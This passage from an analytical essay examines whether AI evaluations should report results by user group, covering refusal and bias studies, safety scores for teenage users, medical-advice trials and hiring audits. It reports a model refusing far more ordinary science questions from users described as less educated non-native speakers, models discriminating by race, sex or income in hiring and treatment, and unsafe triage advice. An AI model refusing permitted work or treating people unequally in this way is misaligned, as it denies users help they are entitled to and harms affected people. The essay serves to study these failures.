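This gap was large enough to affect a choice of model. Per 1,000 questions, Claude would refuse about 34 more than GPT-4 when given no biography, and about 110 more when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker. A college teaching recent immigrants would have had a strong reason to prefer GPT-4, but the general figures would have shown only about a third of the difference.

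The experiment was artificial, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept. Few people give a biography of themselves before asking a science question. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and such models tend to produce caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. But chatbots can now store what users say about themselves and use it in later conversations, so a model may have something like a biography even if the user never wrote one.

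The percentages are also out of date, since developers have replaced all three models. Kempermann and colleagues tested newer models but measured neither accuracy nor refusals, so their study doesn't show whether the problem has gone away. Repeating the 2024 test on a new model would take fairly little work, because the questions already have an answer key.

### The same messages under different names

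In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found much smaller differences. They studied whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names, which it can store and use in later chats. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. They used only opening messages because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

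The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of chats. It compared answers for names that sounded male and female, and for names that sounded Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A language model compared most of the answers, so the researchers didn't have to read large numbers of private chats. The researchers sorted common requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a CV. These tasks covered about a third of all messages.

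They found no statistically significant differences in the quality of answers, including their accuracy and clarity, by gender or by race.

They also counted harmful stereotypes. A pair of answers would count if, for example, the model replied to the same message by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. But a chatbot's answers vary at random, so John will sometimes get the nursing advice instead. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If 12 pairs in 1,000 fitted the stereotype and 11 reversed it, the net rate would be 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

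For gender, the real net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of English messages. It was higher on open-ended tasks, where a model has more freedom in what it writes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except on travel tasks, where a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

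Eloundou and colleagues found that the judging model's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with the average ratings of a diverse group of human raters. The correlation was weaker for race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes deserve less confidence.

These results support people who think general scores are enough. If Mary and John get equally accurate answers, reporting their scores separately adds no information. The study was also large enough to detect very small differences in stereotypes, so its failure to find a difference in quality is stronger evidence than the same result from a few hundred chats would be. In a comparison of four OpenAI models on four tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. A developer could reasonably argue that ordinary improvements to a model were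 dealing with the problem.

Yet the overall rate, which was below 0.1%, also hid GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on stories, which was more than 20 times as high. A company making a storytelling app for children would have needed the results by task to learn to avoid that model, although it would probably have avoided an older model anyway. For most other buyers, the differences between names were too small to affect their choice of model.

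### What a name leaves out

Replaying a message under another name keeps everything else the same, which makes the comparison fair but also removes many of the ways users differ. Women and men may ask about different subjects or write in different styles. If a model does worse on the subjects women ask about more often, changing the name on a man's message won't reveal it. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

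First names are also weak evidence of a user's education, income, disability or skill in written English, and they are an unreliable guide even to gender and race. Those limits help to explain why the two experiments from 2024 had such different results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the model that the user had little schooling, while the OpenAI team gave it only a name. Most real users fall in between, because they don't state their education but their spelling, vocabulary and questions may suggest it.

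The two studies also differed in which models they tested. The OpenAI study included only OpenAI's models, while the most striking results in the other experiment came from Claude. In that experiment, GPT-4 showed only small losses on the science questions for users with little education and almost never refused anyone, so the studies' findings on OpenAI's models differ less than their headline results suggest.

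Neither experiment shows how much worse a model does when someone writes in a language other than English. The low rate of gender stereotypes applies to messages in English, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked every question in English, even for users whose biographies said they spoke it poorly. A native Persian speaker might get better answers in Persian than in English, or considerably worse ones.

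Language should be one of the easier characteristics to report on, because it is evident from the user's message. An evaluator can have people translate a set of questions, then use the same answer key to compare scores across languages. A deployer with Bengali-speaking patients would want that comparison before any result based on names.

### Health advice for clinicians and for the public

OpenAI's more recent documents contain results for a few types of user. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, has separate scores for general health conversations and for the ways clinicians use a model. OpenAI adjusted these scores for length because longer answers tend to earn more points. The card also links to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports but has no section on how well the chatbot works in them.

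| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (general) | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians) | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Luna, the smaller of the two new models, scores 1.7 points below Sol on the general test but 9.9 points below it on the clinicians' test. A website that answers the public's questions about colds might accept Luna, but a hospital would have good reason to want Sol and might not realise this from the general score.

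The two tests use different questions, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other. One way around this is to express Luna's improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant as a share of Sol's. On the general test, Luna gained 1.9 points and Sol gained 3.6, so Luna's share was 53%. On the clinicians' test, Luna gained 5.7 points and Sol gained 15.6, a share of 37%. Luna still looks weaker for clinicians, though by less than the raw gap suggests.

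The same card shows that Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, about as large a reduction as Sol's. On OpenAI's two other sets of factual questions, Luna's reduction was only about 30%, compared with roughly 60% for Sol. Averaging the three sets would make Luna look worse than it is for someone with a hard legal question.

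### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

OpenAI first published separate tests for teenagers in the August card. These tests have stricter rules, so their scores can't be compared directly with general ones, but readers can check whether both moved in the same direction when OpenAI changed models. One subject is emotional reliance, which means treating the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships.

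The table shows OpenAI's scores for the subjects in both sets of tests, plus two that are only in the tests for teenagers. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore, general | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Gore, under 18 | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Sexual content, general | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content, under 18 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
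| Self-harm, general | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, under 18 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Emotional reliance, under 18 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Eating disorders, under 18 | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, under 18 | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |

The general results show Sol performing worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, but the tests for teenagers show no such decline. Luna is ten points ahead of Sol on gore in the general results, while the two are almost level in the tests for teenagers. A company choosing between them for a service aimed at teenagers would therefore have no reason to prefer Luna based on its handling of gore.

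In the table, the June model's lowest score on the tests for teenagers was 0.635, for eating disorders. This was lower than its score on any general test, and the general tests had no category for eating disorders. The new models scored much higher, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models on the tests for teenagers. That is surprising for a rise of 17 points unless there were few test cases.

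OpenAI ran the general tests on the model alone, without the extra filters that ChatGPT adds. Deployers who build on the model without those filters would have to supply their own.

In October, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 in ChatGPT, giving Sol to paying users and Luna to people on the free and cheapest plans. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on the under-18 measure of emotional reliance, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The earlier figure matches the one OpenAI published in August. If the score is the share of replies that keep to the rules, as in OpenAI's general tests, failures on these difficult cases rose from about 7 in 100 to about 27 in 100.

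华尔街见闻 reports that the new models had improved in other ways, making fewer factual errors than their predecessors on almost every measure and better resisting users who try to talk them out of their rules over several messages. Some general safety results had worsened, including those for self-harm, gore and sexual content, which would have given a careful reader some warning. But someone choosing a model by overall capability would have upgraded, which could have been a mistake for a homework service used by 14-year-olds.

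This difference is the most likely of those in OpenAI's recent results to change a decision. A service for teenagers might stay with the older Luna, add its own safeguards or pay for another model. Newer models can also do better for teenagers, as GPT-6 Astra did a month earlier when it beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every category.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. It adds settings, filters and parental controls to the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

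The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same types of account, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new version reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have referred a teenager in crisis to help. The new version also fell below the testers' 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms, and some protections had become worse since the launch.

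OpenAI had given its August models scores of 0.987 and 0.977 for self-harm among users under 18. Both sets of results may be right. A reply can avoid all forbidden content and still fail to tell a suicidal teenager where to get help, so a high score for avoiding harmful content doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of referrals. The outside testers also covered several mental health conditions and used the finished product, while OpenAI's published figures are for the models.

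OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. The testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, even after explicit messages about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but they did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. This suggests that the safeguards may depend on an account's history. If so, tests on new accounts would make them look worse than they are for established users, but teenagers would also be unprotected in their first week.

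The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including some companies whose products it tests, though it says it alone controls what it publishes. It published its assessment on 7 October, the day before free users began to receive GPT-6 Luna, so the assessment can't show whether the lower score for emotional reliance made a difference in practice.

The testers also registered some accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but over many days of testing it never moved those accounts to the teenage version. A teenager in that position gets the adult chatbot, so scores that depend on the stricter rules being switched on don't apply to them.

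## Do benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model?

A health benchmark score rates what a model wrote. A patient also has to describe the symptoms, read the reply and decide whether to call an ambulance, and each of these steps can go wrong even if the model can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how often members of the public got the right answer with a model's help. Below, "Bean and colleagues" refers to the team behind this study, not the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks that Bean also led.

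### A randomised study of medical advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could happen to someone at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

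The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in proportions meant to match the national population, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action for one or two scenarios and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

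The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models wrote when participants asked the questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

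Participants using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out at no more than about 48% of cases. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

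Three models could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did not measurably help users decide what to do, and they made users worse at working out what was wrong.

### Information lost in both directions

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation, while their users did so less than 34.5% of the time. Of the 60 points lost, about 26 were lost before the model had named a relevant condition and at least 34 afterwards.

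To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. One seemed to hold back information deliberately to test the model's answer.

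The models also made mistakes. Two conversations strayed from the problem when the model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In the worst example, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

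Participants also had trouble using correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

A buyer could not have chosen between the models from their scores alone. Of the three, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when it had the full scenario and the best at naming them in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models in conversation were close to the margin of error, so a repeat of the study might rank them differently, but there is no evidence that the model with the best score would have served the public best.

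The exact percentages may not carry over to real patients, because the participants were not ill. A sick person has more reason to be careful and knows details that no written scenario includes, but may also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often use MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, to demonstrate a model's medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues tested the same three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

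An exam question removes most of the difficulties that participants in the study had. Whoever wrote it has already chosen the relevant facts, described them in medical language and put the right answer on a short list. Participants had to decide which facts to mention and then recognise the right answer among several plausible ones.

Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, even though they tested the chatbots in conversation. A language model played the patient in the scenario, in a total of 300 conversations across the three chatbots. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

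Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, depending on the chatbot, and around zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

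Simulated users may be better stand-ins for people on other tasks. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), AI assistants guided either a simulated user or one of three people through the same 36 tasks in a virtual environment. Four assistants had pass rates of 36.1%, 25.0%, 27.8% and 19.4% with the simulated user, and 42.6%, 27.8%, 25.9% and 21.3%, respectively, with people. The assistants ranked in the same order except for the middle two, which were one task apart with the simulated user. Three people is a tiny sample, but someone following instructions may be easier to simulate than someone deciding which symptoms to mention.

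### Would newer models do better?

One objection is that the models were old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the current leaders score 44 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of summer 2024.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper used models about ten points below the best one available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The estimate relies partly on guessed test dates, and the median gap was only 3.5 points in the papers that gave a date. *Frontier Lag* also cautions that using an old model doesn't make a finding wrong.

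More medical knowledge could not have helped much, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. To improve the results, a newer model would have to get more information from people or explain its answer better. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, but several studies have tested parts of it.

The largest study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, researchers at Google had 13,917 users of the Fitbit app describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. The basic version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to keep to health topics. The other four had instructions to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician.

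The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic version. Versions that asked standard questions from medical training were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot also did better than clinicians who had read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask questions.

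Better instructions can therefore recover some of the information that people leave out, even with a model that is now old. This is a reason to leave some testing to deployers, because a hospital that builds on a model writes those instructions and the developer's scores can't reflect them.

But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what users concluded from it. They attribute the drop in the earlier study largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from non-experts, but by that study's figures, more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. An interview does not help a user who reads five possible diagnoses and believes the wrong one.

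Newer models still seem reluctant to ask questions unless instructed to. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from sources such as medical dialogues, in which the right next step was sometimes to ask for more information. A short prompt improved ten of the 11, but even with it, the models asked in only 33.5% of the replies where they should have. They often recommended care before getting the information they needed.

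Newer models seem to handle differences in wording well. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with 115,200 requests and found that a patient's style of speech made no difference to the diagnosis. This is encouraging, given the two haemorrhage messages that got opposite advice. But every request included a history of the illness, which many of the British participants failed to give.

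Advice about urgency may still be weak. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department, the chatbot advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when friends or family had played down the symptoms. The paper also cites a recommendation from self-triage research to evaluate these tools by use and by user group.

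Other studies with real users asked how they felt about the chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people with their own health questions preferred a chatbot that asked about their circumstances. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app, people more often felt ready for a doctor's appointment after a structured conversation than after an ordinary chat. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive. Neither result shows that people understood their condition better. People may feel well prepared because they trust the chatbot, as the participant who trusted one because it "seemed pretty confident" presumably did.

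The gap has therefore probably narrowed at the first step, where people give the model information, at least for chatbots designed to interview them. No good evidence shows whether the public has become better at using the answers.

### Users with some training

People with medical training can benefit far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

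The medical students scored 45 points higher with a model, while members of the British public who used one did worse than people without one. The studies used different cases and measures, so the contrast isn't a precise measure of the difference between students and patients. The rare disease probably made the model more useful to the students, who also know which facts in a case matter. Still, a developer that reported only the students' result would badly mislead readers about what patients could expect.

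Even among clinicians, the evidence is inconsistent. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that earlier trials had differing results. Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Outside medicine, people often gain from a model without matching it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices access to several leading models for biology tasks that could have harmful applications. These novices did better than novices without access on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better still. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested several ways of combining people with a strong model, with more than 420 participants. The best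 combination was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong.

A model's own score is a poor guide to what its users will achieve, and how far off it is depends on who they are. The score may be the right figure for a deployer that wants to automate a task completely, but a clinic that gives patients a chatbot needs to know how well patients do with it.

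### Source users and target users

The way a benchmark's questions and answers are written can also favour some users. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes source users, whose writing and judgments went into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs its scores are supposed to reflect. For MedQA, the source users include the people who wrote the exam questions. The target users might be hospital doctors, medical students or patients, depending on who quotes the score.

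Nayeem and Rafiei examined 11 text benchmarks and five large collections of captioned images. In the text benchmarks, they searched for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries, such as "color" and "colour" or miles and kilometres. The share of matches that followed American conventions ranged from 62.4% in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA.

These shares should be interpreted cautiously. Only 7.6% of TruthfulQA's items contained any of the conventions, compared with 65.9% of MedQA's. When the researchers left out spelling, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but not in MedQA, where they fell to 44.3%. American spelling in a question probably does little harm to a British user, but it matters more if the scoring software rejects a correct answer because of how it is written.

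In one test, researchers rewrote correct answers from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, with another spelling or date order, for example "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025". The score fell from 100% to 33.3% under DROP's exact-match rule, but only to 77.2% under a second DROP measure that gives partial credit for matching words.

The software rejected eight correct answers, but the fall in exact match rests on only 12 answers to 11 questions. The researchers chose originals that had received full marks, and they didn't use a language model. The result shows that the scoring rule can penalise a correct answer, but not how much a model's overall DROP score would fall if it wrote in British English. On TruthfulQA, most measures of correctness didn't change. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the scored answer is a letter.

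Two people scored the documentation that each resource's creators had published, giving 0 if a subject was absent, 1 if it was mentioned, and 2 if the documents included something a reader could inspect, such as data fields or scoring rules. All 16 resources scored 2 for identifying where their content came from and 1 for intended users or settings. The documentation for nine gave some information about the people who had labelled the data or written the answers, and only four mentioned conventions such as spelling or date formats.

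A developer that quotes one of these benchmarks in a model card can't rely on the benchmark's own documents to show whom the score applies to. If the card lists answering the public's health questions as an intended use and gives a MedQA score, readers will take the score as evidence that the model suits that use. The British study tested that inference for one group of target users and found that it did not hold.

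Nayeem and Rafiei offer benchmark creators a checklist that includes the source users, the target users and how the scorer treats other valid answers. Creators can't foresee every use of a benchmark, so developers who quote a score should also have to say who it is meant to inform. A developer could state beside a MedQA score on a model card that the questions come from licensing exams and that nobody has tested whether patients get the same benefit. That sentence would make the lack of evidence visible, as Mitchell and colleagues wanted for untested factors.

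### HealthBench and OpenAI's simulated conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench scores open-ended replies in health conversations against a list of criteria, which is closer to real use than multiple-choice questions. Its clinicians' version is also specific to one type of user. But no patient or clinician has to act on the reply, so HealthBench can't measure the losses that occurred after the British participants received a correct suggestion.

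The adjustment for length involves an assumption about readers, and it changes which model comes first. On the general test, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
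| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Terra has the highest score before the length adjustment and Astra has the highest after it. OpenAI's reason for the adjustment is sensible, since padding can raise a score without helping anyone. People who couldn't choose between two suggested conditions probably wouldn't benefit from a longer reply that suggests four. But a nervous patient and an experienced nurse may need replies of different lengths, and only a test with readers could show when extra detail stops helping each of them.

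The simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm go further than OpenAI's usual tests because the simulated user reacts to the model. The usual tests, including those for emotional reliance and mental health introduced with an update to GPT-5, check only the final reply in a conversation.

The simulated patients in the British study failed to predict how ordinary people would do. That counts less against OpenAI's simulated users, which are deliberately adversarial and meant to find failures, because an unsafe reply is a failure even when the user is simulated. The objection applies fully to treating a high score as proof that real people in distress will be safe, since they may write in ways the simulation doesn't cover.

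As with OpenAI's tests for teenagers, a high score doesn't mean that people get help. The score is also another average, because it measures the share of all replies that are safe. Suppose a test has 100 conversations with 20 replies each, and 95% of the replies are safe. The 100 unsafe replies could be spread out at one per conversation, or five users could have received nothing but unsafe replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that conversations with almost the same overall level of a harmful behaviour could develop very differently from one message to the next. It also found large differences between chatbots tested through the developer interface and the same companies' chat products, so a simulation should run on the product people use.

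OpenAI could check both kinds of test against real people, starting with health questions, where the risk to volunteers is lower. The British researchers paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected their data in eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more, but a leading developer could easily afford it. Finding eight weeks is harder because new models come out every two or three months. A developer might therefore run a smaller study before each release and a full one once a year.

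## Do people affected by a model need results of their own?

Someone who finds a chatbot's health advice useless can close it and ring a doctor, but a rental applicant can't ask for a different model if the landlord sorts applications with a language model, and may never learn that the landlord used one. Developers lose customers when users are unhappy, but affected people like the applicant are rarely customers, so a product can harm them for years without losing subscribers.

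### When users and affected people want different things

In Mitchell and colleagues' surveillance example, the operator worries about missed detections and the people being watched worry about false alarms, but a single threshold affects both kinds of error.

Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop and 20 of them steal something. With a low threshold, the shop's software flags 18 of the thieves and 2% of the honest visitors, or about 200 people. With a high threshold, it flags 12 thieves and 0.1% of the honest visitors, or about 10 people. The owner may think catching six more thieves is well worth the guards' extra time. The roughly 190 more honest visitors the guards stop would probably disagree, and they couldn't learn their own risk of being stopped from a card that gave only the share of thieves caught.

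Users may also fail to notice errors that hurt other people. An employer might have 1,000 applications, 200 of them from suitable candidates, and 20 interviews to offer. If the model never shortlists anyone over 50, the employer can still fill all 20 places with good candidates and be satisfied with the results. The employer doesn't interview the rejected applicants, so it won't discover that some were suitable, and its feedback on the model won't help correct the error.

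A model's users and the people it affects sometimes want the same thing. A wrong diagnosis is bad for both doctor and patient, so a hospital that tests a model for its doctors' benefit will catch many of the errors that would harm patients. Separate results matter most when one person chooses the model or its threshold and someone else is harmed by its errors.

Whether a model treats groups equally is only part of what affected people need to know. Mitchell and colleagues point out that equal false negative rates across groups satisfy one formal definition of fairness, equality of opportunity. Another, equality of odds, also requires equal false positive rates. In hiring, equality of opportunity means that suitable applicants from every group have the same chance of selection. A model that wrongly rejected 60% of suitable applicants in every group would meet that definition, but most suitable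 applicants would still have good reason to object.

### Seventy decisions about invented people

In 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model's decisions about a person changed with that person's age, sex or race (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*). They used a language model to write 70 hypothetical decisions, from approving a loan to granting press credentials. Each called for a yes or a no, and a yes was always good for the person.

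For each decision, they filled in one of nine ages from 20 to 100, one of three genders and one of five racial groups, leaving everything else the same. This produced 135 versions of each decision and 9,450 prompts in all. In a second set of prompts, they stated the age but used names to suggest race and gender, since a real application may include a name without stating either.

They measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. The same gap matters more for borderline cases. A gap of 0.5 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 62%, but a 90% chance only to about 94%. A bias might therefore make little difference to a loan applicant with excellent finances but often change the outcome for one near the cut-off.

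Claude 2.0 favoured women over men and non-white people over white people when the prompts stated these characteristics, and it was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. The gaps were generally smaller when names only suggested race and gender. The researchers could also reduce the gaps by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

These results are for Claude 2.0, which is long obsolete, but the method is still useful because it needs no real applicants and works before anyone has deployed the model. The work also shows that a developer can test its own model for effects on people who will never use it. Anthropic did not permit automated decisions of this kind, but it was sensible for Tamkin and colleagues to test them because some people might ignore the ban.

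The test can't supply the error rates Mitchell and colleagues asked for. The invented loan applicants never repaid or defaulted, so there was no right answer to compare with the model's. Changing an applicant's race can show that the model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, but not which decision was wrong, or how often the model turns down people who would have repaid.

### Models that screen job applicants

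Two audits from 2025 applied similar methods to hiring and got different results for Black applicants.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned gender and race at random, so differences in experience or education could not explain a gap in the scores. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and Black men lower scores than white men. At a given cut-off score, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

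That is a small change for one applicant, but a large employer that received 10,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups would hire 100 to 300 fewer people from the group with the lower scores. Results by race alone would also have been misleading, because they would have combined Black men, to whom the models gave lower scores, with Black women, to whom they generally gave higher scores. *Gender Shades* had shown the same need to look at two characteristics together.

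Earlier work had suggested that simply instructing a model to avoid bias could remove gaps in interview rates between groups of candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open-weight ones. Despite the instruction to avoid bias, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

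This is the most important result for deciding who should test. A developer that used the simple prompt could truthfully report almost no gap, while an employer that added two paragraphs about its culture would get a different result from the same model. Removing names from the CVs might not solve the problem, since the models could infer race or gender from clues such as the college a candidate attended. The models' explanations for their decisions gave no sign of the bias, so a recruiter could not have detected it by reading them.

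The two audits used different CVs, prompts and scoring, and neither shows how a particular employer's software behaves. They do show that a biased model doesn't always disadvantage the groups that human employers have usually disadvantaged. If one model rejects a white man because of his race and another rejects a Black man because of his, the two men have the same complaint. A test that looks for harm in only one direction could miss harm in the other.

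Neither audit varied age, the characteristic on which Claude 2.0 had treated a traditionally disadvantaged group worse. The audits therefore give an older applicant no information about the risk that probably concerns them most. Developers have also released newer models since, and better general scores are no evidence that the gaps have closed.

### Models that advise on patients

When a hospital doctor asks a model what to do next, the doctor is the user and the patient is the affected person. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical details. One version had no social information about the patient, and each of the others added a label such as a race, an income level or homelessness.

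Doctors had also judged what each case required, so the researchers could check whether a recommendation was appropriate against a standard outside the model. The hiring audits had no such standard.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the doctors considered necessary. They recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients labeled as high-income, and basic tests or no tests more often for those labeled as low- or middle-income.

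The amount of care a model recommends for a group is therefore a poor measure of how well that group does. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes the patient to pain and risk, and someone with a broken wrist may reasonably resent a referral to a psychiatrist. Failing to order a needed scan can delay a diagnosis. If a developer reported only the total number of recommendations for each group, overtreatment could be mistaken for better care.

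Much newer models may still have these gaps in treatment. The study of such models in the previous section found that a patient's style of speech made no difference to the diagnosis, but it tested diagnosis rather than treatment, and it varied how patients wrote rather than labelling them as homeless.

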